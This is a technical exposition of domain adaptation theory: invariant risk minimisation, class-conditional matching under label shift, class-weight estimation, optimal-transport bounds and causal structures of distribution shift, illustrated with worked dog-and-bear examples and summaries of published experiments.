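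Under 0–1 loss, requiring domains to share an optimal predictor can be a very weak constraint. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, show this with Coloured MNIST, where colour predicts the label better than the digit does in both training domains but is misleading in the test domain. When digit and colour disagree, colour is right 75% of the time in one training domain and 57% in the other. The best yes/no prediction therefore follows colour in both domains, and invariant risk minimisation with 0–1 loss selects a colour-based classifier that is wrong 90% of the time in the test domain. Log loss would have exposed the problem, because the optimal predicted probabilities differ between the training domains (75% and 57%). Networks are normally trained with log loss or something similar, so this example is mostly a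 warning against judging invariance by accuracy alone.

### One optimal predictor, two error rates

The error rates can differ between domains even when the distribution of Y given Z is the same in both, as the earlier example with ear shapes showed. Another example shows what would be lost by equalising them. Let Z record the apparent ear shape in a photograph and whether the photograph is sharp or blurred. Dogs make up half the animals in both sharp and blurred photographs. On both grass and snow, predicting the species from the ears is wrong for 5% of sharp photographs and 40% of blurred ones. But 90% of the photographs taken on grass are sharp, compared with 10% of those taken on snow.

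The same predictor is optimal in both domains, under any of the losses above. Its error rates are:

- on grass, 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%
- on snow, 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 40% = 36.5%

No predictor that uses these features can do better on snow. The increase comes entirely from harder photographs.

If the features also had the same distribution in both domains, the risks would be equal. But here, equal risk requires the same error rate on sharp and blurred photographs, and the rate on blurred ones can't be below 40%. Requiring equal risk therefore raises the error rate to at least 40% on both grass and snow. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion doesn't distinguish a badly fitted model from noisy data, and can force equally bad predictions everywhere.

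Discarding sharpness to match the features is not enough either. Ear shape alone has the same distribution in both domains, but the error rates stay at 8.5% and 36.5%. The invariant-risk condition now fails, by 0.086 bits if the domains have equal weight, because the probability of "dog" given pointed ears is 0.915 on grass and 0.635 on snow.

Equal risk can still be useful for choosing between several invariant predictors. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) constructed domains with two features, each equal to −1, 0 or 1, and a label of −1 or 1. Given either feature alone, the average label is 0.3 times the feature in every domain, so either can serve as an invariant predictor, though the two together can't. When a feature is 0, the label is equally likely to be −1 or 1. The first feature is nonzero two thirds of the time in every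 domain, but the second can be nonzero almost always or almost never, depending on the domain.

The loss, half the squared error, is 0.47 in every domain for the first feature and ranges from about 0.455 to 0.50 for the second. If the second feature is nonzero more often in the training domains, invariant risk minimisation selects it, even though it is nearly useless in some other domains. Requiring feature matching as well would select the first feature. Kamath and colleagues still consider joint invariance too strict in general, because of the conflict over class proportions.

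### Separating a bad predictor from a hard domain

Wu and colleagues derived an exact formula for the target log loss of the predictor that is optimal in the source. It adds three terms to the source loss:

target loss = source loss + mismatch + change in label noise + change in feature mix

The mismatch is the latent test error, described earlier, of a predictor that fits the source perfectly. It equals the average of KL(p_T(y|z) ‖ p_S(y|z)) over target features. The change in label noise is the label's entropy given z in the target minus its entropy given z in the source, averaged over target features. The change in feature mix is the source's label entropy given z averaged over target features, minus the same entropy averaged over source features.

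The proof starts with the source predictor on the target and changes one thing at a time. It replaces the source predictor with the target's optimal predictor, then the target's labels with labels drawn as in the source, and finally the target's features with the source's. The terms are the changes in loss at these steps, so they must sum to the total change in loss.

For the two examples, in bits:

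| | Pointed ears, 60% and 90% dogs | Sharp and blurred photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Source loss | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| Mismatch | 0.33 | 0 |
| Change in label noise | −0.50 | 0 |
| Change in feature mix | 0 | 0.55 |
| Target loss | 0.80 | 0.90 |

In the left column, the predictor is wrong for the target, but its loss falls because the target is less noisy. Its loss more than doubles in the right column, even though it is perfect for the target there. Comparing source and target loss would therefore rank the two cases in the wrong order. A better predictor from the same features can remove only the mismatch.

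Wu and colleagues use the formula to explain what each family of methods leaves out. Domain-adversarial training addresses the feature mix and ignores the mismatch, while invariant risk minimisation does the opposite. The paper also splits the change in feature mix into a part for target features that occur in the source and a "singular" part for those that never do.

### When the domains do not overlap

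The singular part points to a gap in the invariant-risk condition. If the features Z determine the domain D, then I(D;Y|Z) = 0 whatever the labels Y are, because D adds no information once Z is known. The two intervals discussed earlier are an example, even before any mapping is applied.

The same thing happens to a lesser degree when the features nearly determine the domain. I(D;Y|Z) can't exceed H(D|Z), so if a domain classifier reaches a log loss of 0.05 bits, I(D;Y|Z) is at most 0.05 bits, even if the labels are reversed in the target. A low value is therefore reassuring only if the domain remains uncertain given the features.

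Arjovsky and colleagues state a related restriction in their definition, which requires the average label to agree only at feature values that the domains share. Wu and colleagues show that a predictor can meet this requirement on the sources and still fail in a new domain. They take features that work perfectly in every domain and add one bit, which is 0 for every source input and 1 for every target input. The predictor can give this bit enough weight to predict 1 for every target input. On the sources, it makes no errors, the features match, and the invariant-risk condition holds, but it is wrong half the time in a target with balanced classes.

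*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves a similar result for data drawn from Gaussian clusters. It constructs a predictor that matches the best invariant predictor on nearly all of the training data and the ordinarily trained predictor on the rest. The constructed predictor almost satisfies the practical version of the invariance condition, but on a test domain far enough from the training domains, it behaves like the ordinarily trained predictor on nearly every example.

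### Measuring concept shift without overlap

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, argue that lack of overlap also undermines the usual error bounds. The bound of Zhao and colleagues includes the average difference between the labelling functions f_S and f_T. Averaging over the target requires the value of f_S at target points, but where the source has no examples, f_S can have any value without contradicting the source distribution. If 20% of the target lies in that region and f_T is always 0 or 1, the region can contribute anything from 0 to 0.2 to the average.

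The bound still holds for every permitted choice of f_S, but no amount of data can settle the value. The formula of Wu and colleagues has the same problem. Outside the source, its individual terms depend on how one defines the source's label distribution, although their sum is always the loss of the predictor's output.

Chen and Xia replace the pointwise comparison with one based on optimal transport. If the source distribution is a pile of sand that has to be moved into the shape of the target distribution, a transport plan γ specifies how much sand goes from each source point x_S to each target point x_T. The best plan, γ*, minimises the average distance moved plus β times the mutual information between x_S and x_T. This penalty favours spreading the sand from each source point over more target points, and when β > 0 the best plan is unique.

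The minimum itself is their measure of covariate shift, S_cov. Their concept shift is the average difference between labels at the two ends of the plan:

S_cpt = average over (x_S, x_T) in γ* of W₁( p_S(y|x_S), p_T(y|x_T) )

where W₁ is the transport distance between the two label distributions, with no penalty. Each label distribution is used only at points where its own domain has examples, so S_cpt is always well defined. The bound is

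target error ≤ source error + L_h·L′·S_cov + L·S_cpt

L_h limits how fast the predictor's output can change with its input, L limits how fast the loss can change with the label, and L′ limits how fast the loss can change with the prediction. Unlike the earlier bounds, this one also covers regression, and it allows for random labels.

S_cpt can be well defined without giving a useful bound. In the interval example, every transport plan has an average distance of 2, so the penalty alone determines the best plan, which pairs points at random. Half of the pairs have different labels, so S_cpt is 1/2, and it stays 1/2 if the target labels are reversed. With absolute error as the loss, the bound is the source error plus 2L_h plus 1/2. The source error is at least 1/2 − L_h/4, so the bound is at least 1 for every predictor.

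Chen and Xia estimate both shifts from labelled samples of the two domains, so their method can diagnose a shift only once target labels are available. Their estimate of S_cpt compares the individual labels of paired examples, which overstates the shift when labels are noisy. With the 25% label noise in Coloured MNIST, 37.5% of the pairs would have different labels even if the plan paired only digits of the same class.

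They tested the bound on Coloured MNIST and on PACS, a set of 9,991 images of objects in several styles, such as photographs and sketches. They computed it from the networks' features at regular checkpoints during training, and compared ordinary training with CORAL and MMD, two methods that reduce the distance between feature distributions. On Coloured MNIST the bound followed the test error closely, and both the bound and the error were lower with CORAL and MMD. On PACS the bound was much looser, though it still moved with the test error within each run.

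These results support using the bound to track a model or to compare similar ones. They are weaker evidence that the bound can guarantee a particular error rate, especially on PACS.

### Matching supports instead of distributions

If the problem is that the target has features the source lacks, a natural remedy is to require only that every domain have the same support, meaning that the same feature values occur in each, in whatever proportions. Ruan and colleagues prove that this is exactly the right requirement in an idealised setting.

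The argument considers a learner that sees the complete distribution of one source domain and picks any predictor with the lowest possible risk there. The features' score is the target risk of the worst such predictor, averaged over pairs of domains. The argument assumes that the same predictor is Bayes-optimal in every domain and that every prediction it can make occurs in each domain. Under 0–1 loss, for example, each class must be the best prediction for some input in each domain.

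Their Theorem 1 then states that features are optimal if and only if they

1. allow the lowest possible risk for a single predictor across all domains, and
2. have the same support in every domain.

A predictor with the lowest source risk must give the best answer for every feature value that occurs in the source, so it is also optimal on a target that contains only those values. If the target contains even one other value, some predictor with the lowest source risk gives a bad answer for it.

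The support condition avoids the conflict over class proportions. With 50% dogs on grass and 90% on snow, the feature "species" violates feature matching, but its support is {dog, bear} in both domains and it predicts perfectly. In the photograph example, sharp and blurred pictures occur in both domains, so the features already meet the support condition and nothing needs to be discarded. The sliding map in the interval example also matches supports, but it fails the risk requirement because every classifier's two error rates add to 1.

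Checking the risk requirement takes labels from every domain, or a substitute for them. Ruan and colleagues prove that this kind of knowledge is necessary. They show that for every target outside the source's support on which a learned representation beats a constant one, there are many on which it does worse.

Their experiments on PACS illustrate how much the results depend on considering the worst case. They trained the final classifier on source data and mislabelled target images, to find a predictor that fits the source but does badly on the target. The average log loss on the target was 3.5 with ordinary features. It was 0.8 with one penalty that encourages matching supports, and about 0 with another. When they trained the features without the target domain, the loss was 4.2 even with a penalty, which is worse than guessing evenly among the seven classes. Without the mislabelled images,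 a penalty raised accuracy only from 95.9% to 96.7%.

Gains on domains absent from training were also modest. Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of CLIP with and without a penalty on five benchmarks. The penalty added between 0.8 and 2.0 percentage points on four of them and subtracted 0.2 on the camera-trap photographs.

### Limited predictors and limited data

Ruan and colleagues note that their theorem assumes unlimited data and allows any function as a predictor. Without these assumptions, proportions matter again, even when the supports match and Y given Z is the same everywhere.

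Suppose the only feature is body size. In both domains, small animals are bear cubs, medium ones are dogs and large ones are adult bears.

| | Cubs | Dogs | Adult bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass (source) | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Snow (target) | 10% | 45% | 45% |

An unrestricted predictor makes no mistakes in either domain. If the predictor is restricted to a single size cut-off, with "dog" on one side and "bear" on the other, the best rule on grass is to call everything of medium size or larger a dog, which is wrong 10% of the time. That rule is wrong 45% of the time on snow, where the best rule puts the cut-off between dogs and adult bears.

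In this case, feature matching solves the problem. If g measures how far an animal is from medium size, the features have the same distribution in both domains, and one cut-off separates dogs from bears perfectly.

The restriction also distorts estimates of I(D;Y|Z). Li and colleagues estimate it as the difference between the best loss without and with knowledge of the domain, relying on neural networks to come close to the true optimum. With a single cut-off, the best shared rule is wrong 27.5% of the time and separate rules are wrong 10% of the time, which looks like a violation even though I(D;Y|Z) is zero. Krueger and colleagues note that, in training, a model with little capacity may neglect inputs that are rare in the source, and that a method that trains only for invariant prediction does not discourage this.

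Restricting the predictor can also change which features count as invariant. The practical version of invariant risk minimisation considers only linear predictors. Kamath and colleagues show that this reduces to a weak test, namely that multiplying the model's output by a constant can't lower its loss in any training domain. They applied it to a simplified Coloured MNIST in which the digit agrees with the label 90% of the time, and colour agrees 80% and 75% of the time in training but 10% in the test domain. The losses are half the squared error:

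| | First training domain | Second training domain | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Invariant, any predictor | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Invariant, linear predictor | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The linear version accepts a model that relies on colour even more than an ordinarily trained model does. Adding training domains of the same kind doesn't help, because the model passes the test however strongly colour is linked to the label. But all three models give the same yes/no answers and are wrong 10% of the time in every domain, so they differ only in their confidence.

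Even a true invariance does not hold exactly in finite data. Kamath and colleagues imitated sampling noise by shifting the agreement rates in three training domains by at most half a percentage point. After that, only the predictor that always outputs zero still passed the linear test exactly. Any practical method therefore has to tolerate small violations, up to some chosen limit.

Scarce data also affect the predictor itself. Suppose the source contains only nine blurred photographs of animals with pointed ears, and 60% of such animals are dogs. A majority vote over the nine labels gives "bear" 27% of the time. This hardly affects the source error if such photographs are 1% of the source, but it affects the target error a great deal if they are half of the target. The bound of Johansson and colleagues, described earlier, has a term for such cases. With matched features, a value common in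 the target is also common in the source. But matching may discard label information, so Johansson and colleagues usually prefer to increase the overlap by collecting more data.

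## Does matching features within each class solve the problem?

When dogs make up half the animals on grass and 90% of those on snow, features that tell the species apart perfectly can't have the same overall distribution in both domains. They can still satisfy class-conditional matching, I(D;Z|Y) = 0. Tachet des Combes and colleagues call this generalised label shift, because it applies the classical label-shift condition to the features instead of the photographs.

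By the chain rule, the condition reduces the total I(D;Y,Z) to its minimum, I(D;Y), which is 0.147 bits here, so neither I(D;Z) nor I(D;Y|Z) can exceed that amount. A perfect classifier satisfies the condition whatever the class proportions, because every dog has the same feature value on grass and on snow. A constant feature and the ear shape from the earlier example also satisfy it.

### Errors class by class

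A predictor's error rate in a domain is the average of its error rates on the separate classes, weighted by how common each class is. Tachet des Combes and colleagues use this to split the gap between domains. Their Theorem 3.1 states that

|source error − target error| ≤ L·B + 2(k−1)·Δ

Here L is the sum of the absolute differences in class proportions over the k classes. B is the predictor's error rate on its worst class in the source. Δ is the largest difference between domains in how often the predictor mistakes one particular class for another.

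The proof changes the source into the target in two steps. Replacing the source's class proportions with the target's changes the error by at most L·B. Replacing the source's per-class error rates with the target's changes it by at most (k−1)·Δ, because each class has k−1 possible wrong answers. (The factor of 2 in the theorem is therefore unnecessary.)

If the features match within each class, any predictor that uses only those features has the same error rate on dogs in both domains, and likewise on bears, so Δ is zero. Suppose it misclassifies 5% of dogs and 20% of bears. Its error rate is 12.5% on grass and 6.5% on snow, a gap of 6 percentage points. The theorem's upper bound on this gap is 0.8 × 20% = 16 points.

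Theorem 3.2 covers this case directly. Under class-conditional matching,

source error + target error ≤ 2B

Each error rate is an average of the same per-class rates, so neither can exceed the worst of them. In the example, the two errors sum to 19%, below the bound of 40%. For the same reason, the target error alone is at most 20% for any mixture of dogs and bears. By contrast, matching the overall feature distributions would force the two errors to sum to at least 40%.

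These results suggest training for low error on every class, including the rare ones. Tachet des Combes and colleagues therefore weight the classification loss so that each class counts equally. They also point out that their bound, unlike earlier ones, doesn't involve the unknown labelling functions. But it does involve Δ, which is just as hard to observe without target labels.

### The best answer still depends on the class proportions

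A low limit on the error doesn't make the source predictor optimal in the target. Bayes' rule gives the target probability of a class as

p_T(y|z) = w_y·p_S(y|z) / Σ w_y′·p_S(y′|z), where w_y = P_T(Y=y) / P_S(Y=y)

and the sum runs over all classes y′. Suppose the features of an animal give it a 0.3 probability of being a dog on grass. When the share of dogs goes from 50% to 90%, the weight for dogs is 1.8 and the weight for bears is 0.2. The dog's score becomes 0.3 × 1.8 = 0.54 and the bear's 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the probability of "dog" on snow is 0.54/0.68 = 0.79. The best answer changes from "bear" to "dog", although dogs and bears each have the same features as before.

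With ear shape as the feature, the best rule on grass is to call pointed ears "dog" and round ears "bear". It is wrong 20% of the time in both domains, which meets the bound of Theorem 3.2 exactly. On snow, even an animal with round ears has a 69% chance of being a dog, so the best rule is to always answer "dog". That rule is wrong only 10% of the time, but it misses every bear. If missing a bear is worse than mistaking a dog for a bear, the corrected probabilities are still right, but the threshold for answering "dog" should be higher.

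The correction matters only where classes overlap in feature space, because elsewhere each class probability is 0 or 1 and positive weights don't change it. In *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, Luo and Ren (2024) likewise find that if features match within each class and the classes don't overlap, one predictor can be perfect in both domains, while any overlap leaves some error in each. They also prove that when features match within each class, reweighting the source classes by w gives the source the same joint distribution of features and labels as the target. Every predictor then has the same risk on the reweighted source as on the target, and the two have the same Bayes-optimal predictor.

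Luo and Ren also claim that class-conditional matching is necessary for the labelling rules to agree across domains. Their theorem assumes that I(D;Y) is at least as large as I(D;Z), from which the result follows by the chain rule. Without that assumption, the claim is false. In the earlier example of sharp and blurred photographs, the label depended on the features in the same way on grass and on snow, but within each species the share of sharp photographs was 90% in one domain and 10% in the other. Luo and Ren defend the assumption by proving that it holds whenever the features match within classes, but then their lower bound on the disagreement is zero.

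Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, derives a result that could make matching unnecessary. If there are class-conditionally matched features that keep all of the input's label information in both domains, the formula above also holds with the photograph X in place of Z, so an ordinary source model needs only the right class weights. The result applies only if every target photograph could have occurred in the source, which rules out moving from synthetic images to real ones. The weights must still be found, and Tasche notes that this kind of shift can't always be identified from target inputs alone.

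### Estimating the class weights

Without target labels, we can't count the dogs on snow directly. Counting the model's "dog" predictions gives the wrong number because the model makes mistakes. The ear rule labels 74% of the animals on snow as dogs, when the true share is 90%.

The source labels show how often each kind of mistake occurs. Let C be the confusion matrix on the source, with entries C_{y,y′} = P_S(prediction = y, label = y′), and let μ be the vector of prediction frequencies on the target. If the features match within each class, then μ = Cw, and therefore

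w = C⁻¹μ

For the ear rule, 40% of grass pictures are dogs that it calls dogs, 10% are bears that it calls dogs, and so on. This gives two equations:

- 0.4·w_dog + 0.1·w_bear = 0.74
- 0.1·w_dog + 0.4·w_bear = 0.26

The solution is w_dog = 1.8 and w_bear = 0.2. Multiplying each weight by the source share of 50% gives the true shares of 90% and 10%.

The inverse amplifies sampling noise when the classifier is poor. An error of one point in the target frequencies shifts the estimated share of dogs by 1.7 points if the classifier is 80% accurate on each species, and by 10 points if it is 55% accurate. Tachet des Combes and colleagues therefore choose the weights that minimise the squared difference between Cw and μ, while requiring that no weight is negative and that the resulting class proportions sum to 1.

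An older alternative, the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, alternates between correcting the probabilities and re-estimating the class proportions. On snow, the first estimates of the share of dogs would be 50%, 64%, 73% and 78%, and would keep rising towards 90%. Tasche extends the method to numerical labels and shows that each step brings the implied feature distribution closer to the observed one. But a good fit doesn't guarantee the right answer. In his example, a numerical label influences a feature with only two possible values, and the frequencies of those values aren't enough to determine the whole label distribution. Run from three different starting points, the method reproduced the target frequency of 40% almost exactly each time but gave clearly different label distributions.

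### Matching without target labels

The full procedure of Tachet des Combes and colleagues repeats three steps during training:

1. Estimate w from the classifier's outputs on source and target data.
2. Give each source example the weight of its class, so that the source has the estimated target proportions.
3. Train the features so that a domain classifier can't distinguish the reweighted source from the target.

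The third step still matches overall distributions, because matching within classes would need target labels. If the features match within each class and the weights are correct, the reweighted source and the target have the same overall distribution. For the converse, Theorem 3.3 also assumes that the feature space divides into regions, one for each class, and that all examples of a class fall in that class's region in both domains. Each region then contains only one class, so matching the overall distributions also matches the features within each class.

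This is a strong assumption about the target. It implies that a single predictor is perfect in both domains, which is the result that training is supposed to produce. Tachet des Combes and colleagues argue that the assumption is at least consistent with the goal of reducing error.

The procedure can fail when the classifier relies on fur colour. Suppose that every dog on grass is pale and every bear dark, while every dog on snow is dark and every bear pale. Dogs make up 90% of the animals on snow, so 90% of the animals there are dark. The rule learned on grass classifies the dark animals as bears, so the procedure estimates that 10% of the animals on snow are dogs. It then reweights the grass pictures until 10% of the animals are pale and 90% are dark, which matches the features on snow exactly. The source error is zero and the weight estimate is stable, but the weights are based on swapped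 proportions of dogs and bears, and every prediction on snow is wrong.

Their Lemma 3.3 is consistent with this. When the source error is zero and the reweighted features match, the estimate reproduces the current weights, which they note need not be the true ones. Theorem 3.4 bounds the remaining within-class mismatch, but the bound includes the target error, which is 100% in this example.

Ordinary training is also circular. The weight estimate is reliable once the features match within classes, but training uses the estimate to make them match. In *Optimal Transport for Conditional Domain Matching and Label Shift*, Rakotomamonjy, Flamary and colleagues (2021) criticise the confusion-matrix method for this and report that it breaks down when the within-class mismatch is large.

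Their alternative first sorts the target features into as many clusters as there are classes, and uses the cluster sizes as the class proportions. Optimal transport then pairs each cluster with a source class to minimise the total distance between them. Training minimises the transport distance between the reweighted source and the target. This avoids estimating the class proportions with a classifier that may be wrong, but it assumes that the clusters are the classes and that the pairing with the smallest total distance is correct. In the fur example, it would pair the pale bears on snow with the pale dogs on grass and make the same mistake.

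### How well the correction works

Tachet des Combes and colleagues added reweighting to domain-adversarial training and tested it on the digits, VisDA and Office benchmarks described earlier, averaging five runs. On the original benchmarks, it raised average accuracy by 1.2 to 2.7 percentage points. The gains were larger on the unbalanced versions. Target accuracy on three of these, in percent, was:

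| Benchmark | Adversarial training | With estimated weights | With true weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 83.2 | 92.5 | 94.5 |
| VisDA | 52.9 | 60.2 | 62.1 |
| Office-Home | 51.8 | 57.6 | 60.9 |

On the fourth, Office-31, estimated weights added 6.4 points. The estimates never fully converged to the true weights, which probably explains part of the difference between the last two columns. Over the 100 digit tasks with varying class proportions, estimated weights added an average of 6.6 points and true weights added 8.1.

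They also reweighted a variant of adversarial training whose domain classifier receives the model's predictions along with the features. This variant already encourages some matching within classes, and reweighting improved it less, raising its accuracy on the unbalanced digits from 88.2% to 93.2%.

Luo and Ren separated the effects of the two corrections more directly. They matched features within classes, using the model's own predictions as target labels, and varied the proportion of source images they kept from half of the classes. Averaged over nine proportions, accuracy was 57.4% with overall matching, 57.5% with reweighting alone, 69.9% with within-class matching and 71.4% with both. Within-class matching accounts for nearly all of the gain from using both. Adding reweighting to it raised accuracy by 1.1 points when they kept 10% of those images and 1.4 points when they kept 90%, so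 the benefit didn't grow with the difference in class proportions. Reweighting matters more in the method of Tachet des Combes and colleagues, because its matching step compares overall distributions and therefore depends on the weights.

A larger independent test was less favourable to these specialised methods. In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) trained more than 30,000 models on 560 source–target pairs built from 14 datasets of images, text and tables. They varied the target's class proportions and kept the source fixed, reasoning that practitioners can often curate their training data but not the data their models meet in use. When the proportions differed greatly, popular adaptation methods often did worse than a model trained only on the source. Methods designed for this situation, including one from Tachet des Combes and colleagues, also often failed to beat the source-only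 model.

Garg and colleagues got better results with a simpler correction. They balanced the classes in the source, used the model's predictions to roughly balance them in the target, and ran an existing adaptation method on the result. They then multiplied the class probabilities by the estimated target proportions and rescaled them, which is the posterior correction above for a balanced source. This often added 2 to 10 points of accuracy when the class proportions differed greatly between source and target, and changed it by less than half a point when they didn't differ. They also criticise earlier work for using target labels to select models, a problem that also affects the results of Tachet des Combes and colleagues. So there is good evidence for correcting class proportions, but weaker evidence for doing it inside the matching loss than the original experiments suggested.

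### Classes that only one domain contains

In the extreme case, a class is missing from one domain. If the grass pictures include wolves and the snow pictures don't, the correct weight for wolves is zero, and the setting is called partial domain adaptation. If wolves appear only on snow, the setting is called open-set adaptation. No finite weight can then turn the source into the target, and the model has to recognise wolves as something new.

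Estimated weights are rarely exactly zero. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Domain Adaptation via Importance Sampling-based Shift Correction*, argue that examples of a class missing from the target therefore keep influencing training. Instead of weighting the old training set, their method draws a new one with the estimated target proportions. It makes each new example by blending two source examples of the same class. Blending makes the classes more compact, which may reduce overlap. But resampling doesn't correct a wrong estimate. If the target has no wolves but the method estimates that 2% of its animals are wolves, about 2% of the new training examples will be wolves.

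Ren, Guo and Yan (2026), in *Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift*, extend the error decomposition to both settings. Their bound has the same two kinds of term for the shared classes, and adds the source error from source-only classes and the target error from target-only classes. The last term can be large. If 30% of the animals on snow are wolves and the model can answer only "dog" or "bear", this term contributes 30 percentage points.

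To find the unshared examples, Ren and colleagues use a form of optimal transport that moves mass only between examples with the same label, using predicted labels in the target. In the open-set case, each source example sends out the same amount of mass, with more going to nearby target examples. The method treats target examples that receive less than half the average mass as belonging to new classes and those that receive more than the average as shared. It assigns those in between to neither group. This assumes that, among examples with the same predicted label, those from shared classes lie closer to the source examples than those from new classes do. They consider this more realistic than a single distance threshold for all classes, because the variation within one class can exceed the distance between two others. The method still requires knowing which domain contains the extra classes.

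In the open-set experiments, they scored each method by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on shared classes and its accuracy on new classes, which is high only if both are high. Their method scored 84.4% on Image-CLEF, a benchmark of 12 image classes, against 81.4% for the best competitor. It roughly matched the best competitors on Office-31 (93.4% against 93.3%) and Office-Home (70.3% against 70.7%).

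The effect of class weighting is easier to see in the partial setting. On Office-Home with 25 of the 65 classes in the target, Ren and colleagues list accuracies of 61.7% for ordinary adversarial training, 62.1% for an early method that weights source classes by the model's average predictions on the target, and 78.7% for their own method. Weights from an unreliable classifier seem to help very little here, although the methods also differ in other ways.

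### Measuring the label information that remains

A constant satisfies class-conditional matching just as a useful feature does, so a separate measure is needed of how much label information the features keep. In their work on mapping building damage, Wang and colleagues use the conditional entropy H(Y|Z) in the target, which they treat as lost discriminability. When 90% of the animals on snow are dogs, H(Y|Z) is 0 bits for the species, 0.36 for ear shape and 0.47 for a constant, although all three match within classes. A low value shows that the features could support a good predictor, but not that the source predictor will classify correctly from them. Fur colour also gives 0 bits, even though its relation to species reverses on snow.

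Wang and colleagues use this quantity to argue for labelling a few target examples. For each of three disasters absent from the source data, they labelled only 400 damaged buildings. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of damaged buildings found with the share of damage predictions that are correct. A model trained only on earlier disasters scored 39% on a tornado, 30% on a volcanic eruption and 41% on a wildfire, while their method scored 92%, 83% and 91%.

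One part of the method pulls together the features of buildings with the same predicted class, and another uses the labelled buildings to refine the predicted labels of the rest. The score for the eruption was 49% with only the first part and 74% with only the second. Pulling together the features of buildings that the model wrongly puts in the same class can make damaged and undamaged buildings harder to tell apart.

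## How does the cause of the shift decide which condition works?

The right condition to enforce depends on how the data were generated. In the earlier example, ear shape satisfied class-conditional matching but neither feature matching nor the invariant-risk condition, because an animal's species affects its ear shape in the same way on grass and on snow. If the features had caused the label instead, a different condition would have held.

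### Reading independence off a causal graph

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Two variables can be related only if an open path joins them, whichever way its arrows point. Learning the value of a variable in the middle of a path closes the path. The exception is a variable that both neighboring arrows on the path point into, where the path is closed at first and learning the value opens it. For example, if either snow or old age can turn fur pale, learning that a pale animal has never seen snow makes old age more likely.

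Suppose first that the features cause the label. Smoking causes a disease, and 10% of people smoke in one town and 50% in another, so the graph is D → Z → Y. In both towns, 20% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers fall ill. Conditioning on smoking blocks the path from D to Y, so the invariant-risk condition holds. The feature distribution differs between the towns, and it also differs within classes, since smokers make up 31% of the ill in the first town and 80% in the second.

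In the example of species and ears, the graph is D → Y → Z. Conditioning on the species blocks the path from D to Z, so class-conditional matching holds. The other two conditions fail if the class proportions differ between domains and the ears carry any information about the species.

Feature matching corresponds to a third graph, D → Y ← Z, where the domain affects the label, but not through the features. The arrows meet at Y, so Z and D are independent, but the label's dependence on the features can change completely across domains.

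Variables that are connected in a graph can still be independent in the data. Fur colour, whose relation to the label reversed between grass and snow, has the graph D → Z ← Y, which guarantees none of the three conditions. It still satisfied feature matching because the numbers happened to cancel. A condition that holds in the data is therefore weak evidence about the graph.

The direction of causation can also be debatable. Species affects how a photograph looks, but if an annotator chose the label by looking at the photograph, the photograph causes the label.

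### Three families of shift

Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, answer this question for a broad class of shifts. They assume nuisance factors, such as lighting, affect the input but not the label. A hidden common cause links the nuisance factors to the label, and only the distribution of that cause changes between domains. The stable features are those that would stay the same if someone changed the nuisance factors.

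They prove that every such shift belongs to one of three families, which differ in how the hidden cause reaches the label:

| Hidden cause acts on | Example | Condition the stable features meet | Does one predictor suit every domain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label, which causes the stable features | Eye disease from retina photographs | Class-conditional matching | Yes, apart from changes in class proportions |
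| The stable features, which cause the label | Disease from a mixed set of medical tests | Invariant-risk condition | Yes |
| The label directly, alongside the stable features | Whether readers find a review helpful | Feature matching | Not in general |

In the review example, upbeat people may tend both to write upbeat reviews and to rate reviews as helpful, and book reviews may attract more upbeat people than electronics reviews do. Removing the upbeat tone from the features would make the features match across products, but readers of book reviews and readers of electronics reviews could still judge helpfulness differently.

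By the theorem, stable features meet the condition for their family, but features that meet it are not necessarily stable. Enforcing a condition from the wrong family can push a model towards the nuisance factors.

Data augmentation does not require choosing a family. If a researcher can vary the nuisance factors directly, for example by changing the brightness of a retina photograph, the model can learn to produce the same features for every version. Wang and Veitch prove that this recovers the best stable predictor in all three families, provided that the changes cover every value of the nuisance factors and leave the stable features unchanged. Both requirements are hard to meet in practice. For instance, recolouring a bird can make it look like another species.

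Wang and Veitch suggest that within-class matching worked better than overall matching in the experiments of Tachet des Combes and colleagues because the label causes the features in those benchmarks. This explanation is plausible but was offered after the fact, and differences in class proportions also explain the result. Wang and Veitch leave open how often real shifts have any stable structure of this kind.

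### When selection depends on the environment or on the label

Federici and colleagues approach the question through data selection. Let D mark whether an example belongs to the training or test data, and let E, the environment, be a finer record of its source, such as the camera location. A method can compare environments within the training data but has no access to the test data. Their Propositions 4 and 5 give conditions under which comparing environments limits the shift between training and test.

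Proposition 4 covers selection that depends only on the environment and chance, as when a researcher trains on some camera locations and tests on others. Then

I(D;Y|Z) ≤ I(E;Y|Z)

Knowing both D and E gives at least as much information about the label as knowing D alone, and D adds nothing once E is known. Therefore, if the label depends on the features in the same way in every environment, it also depends on them in the same way in training and test.

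This no longer holds when selection also depends on the label. Suppose that 80% of animals with pointed ears are dogs at every location, but a curator puts 80% of the dogs and 20% of the bears into the training set and leaves the rest for the test set. Among animals with pointed ears, dogs then make up 94% of the training data and 50% of the test data.

Proposition 5 allows for this. If selection depends on the environment, the label and chance,

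I(D;Y|Z) ≤ I(D;Y) + I(E;Z|Y)

By the chain rule, I(D;Y|Z) is at most I(D;Y) + I(D;Z|Y). D gives no further information about the features once E and Y are known, so I(D;Z|Y) is at most I(E;Z|Y). If the features have the same distribution within each class across environments, I(E;Z|Y) is zero, and the change in labelling, I(D;Y|Z), is at most the change in class proportions, I(D;Y). This bound is zero if the proportions are the same in training and test. If they differ but the test proportions are known, reweighting the classes can correct the predictions.

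Both right-hand sides cover all environments, including those in the test data. A method can reduce these terms to zero only in the training environments, and they may still be nonzero in the test environments.

### Three coloured-digit datasets

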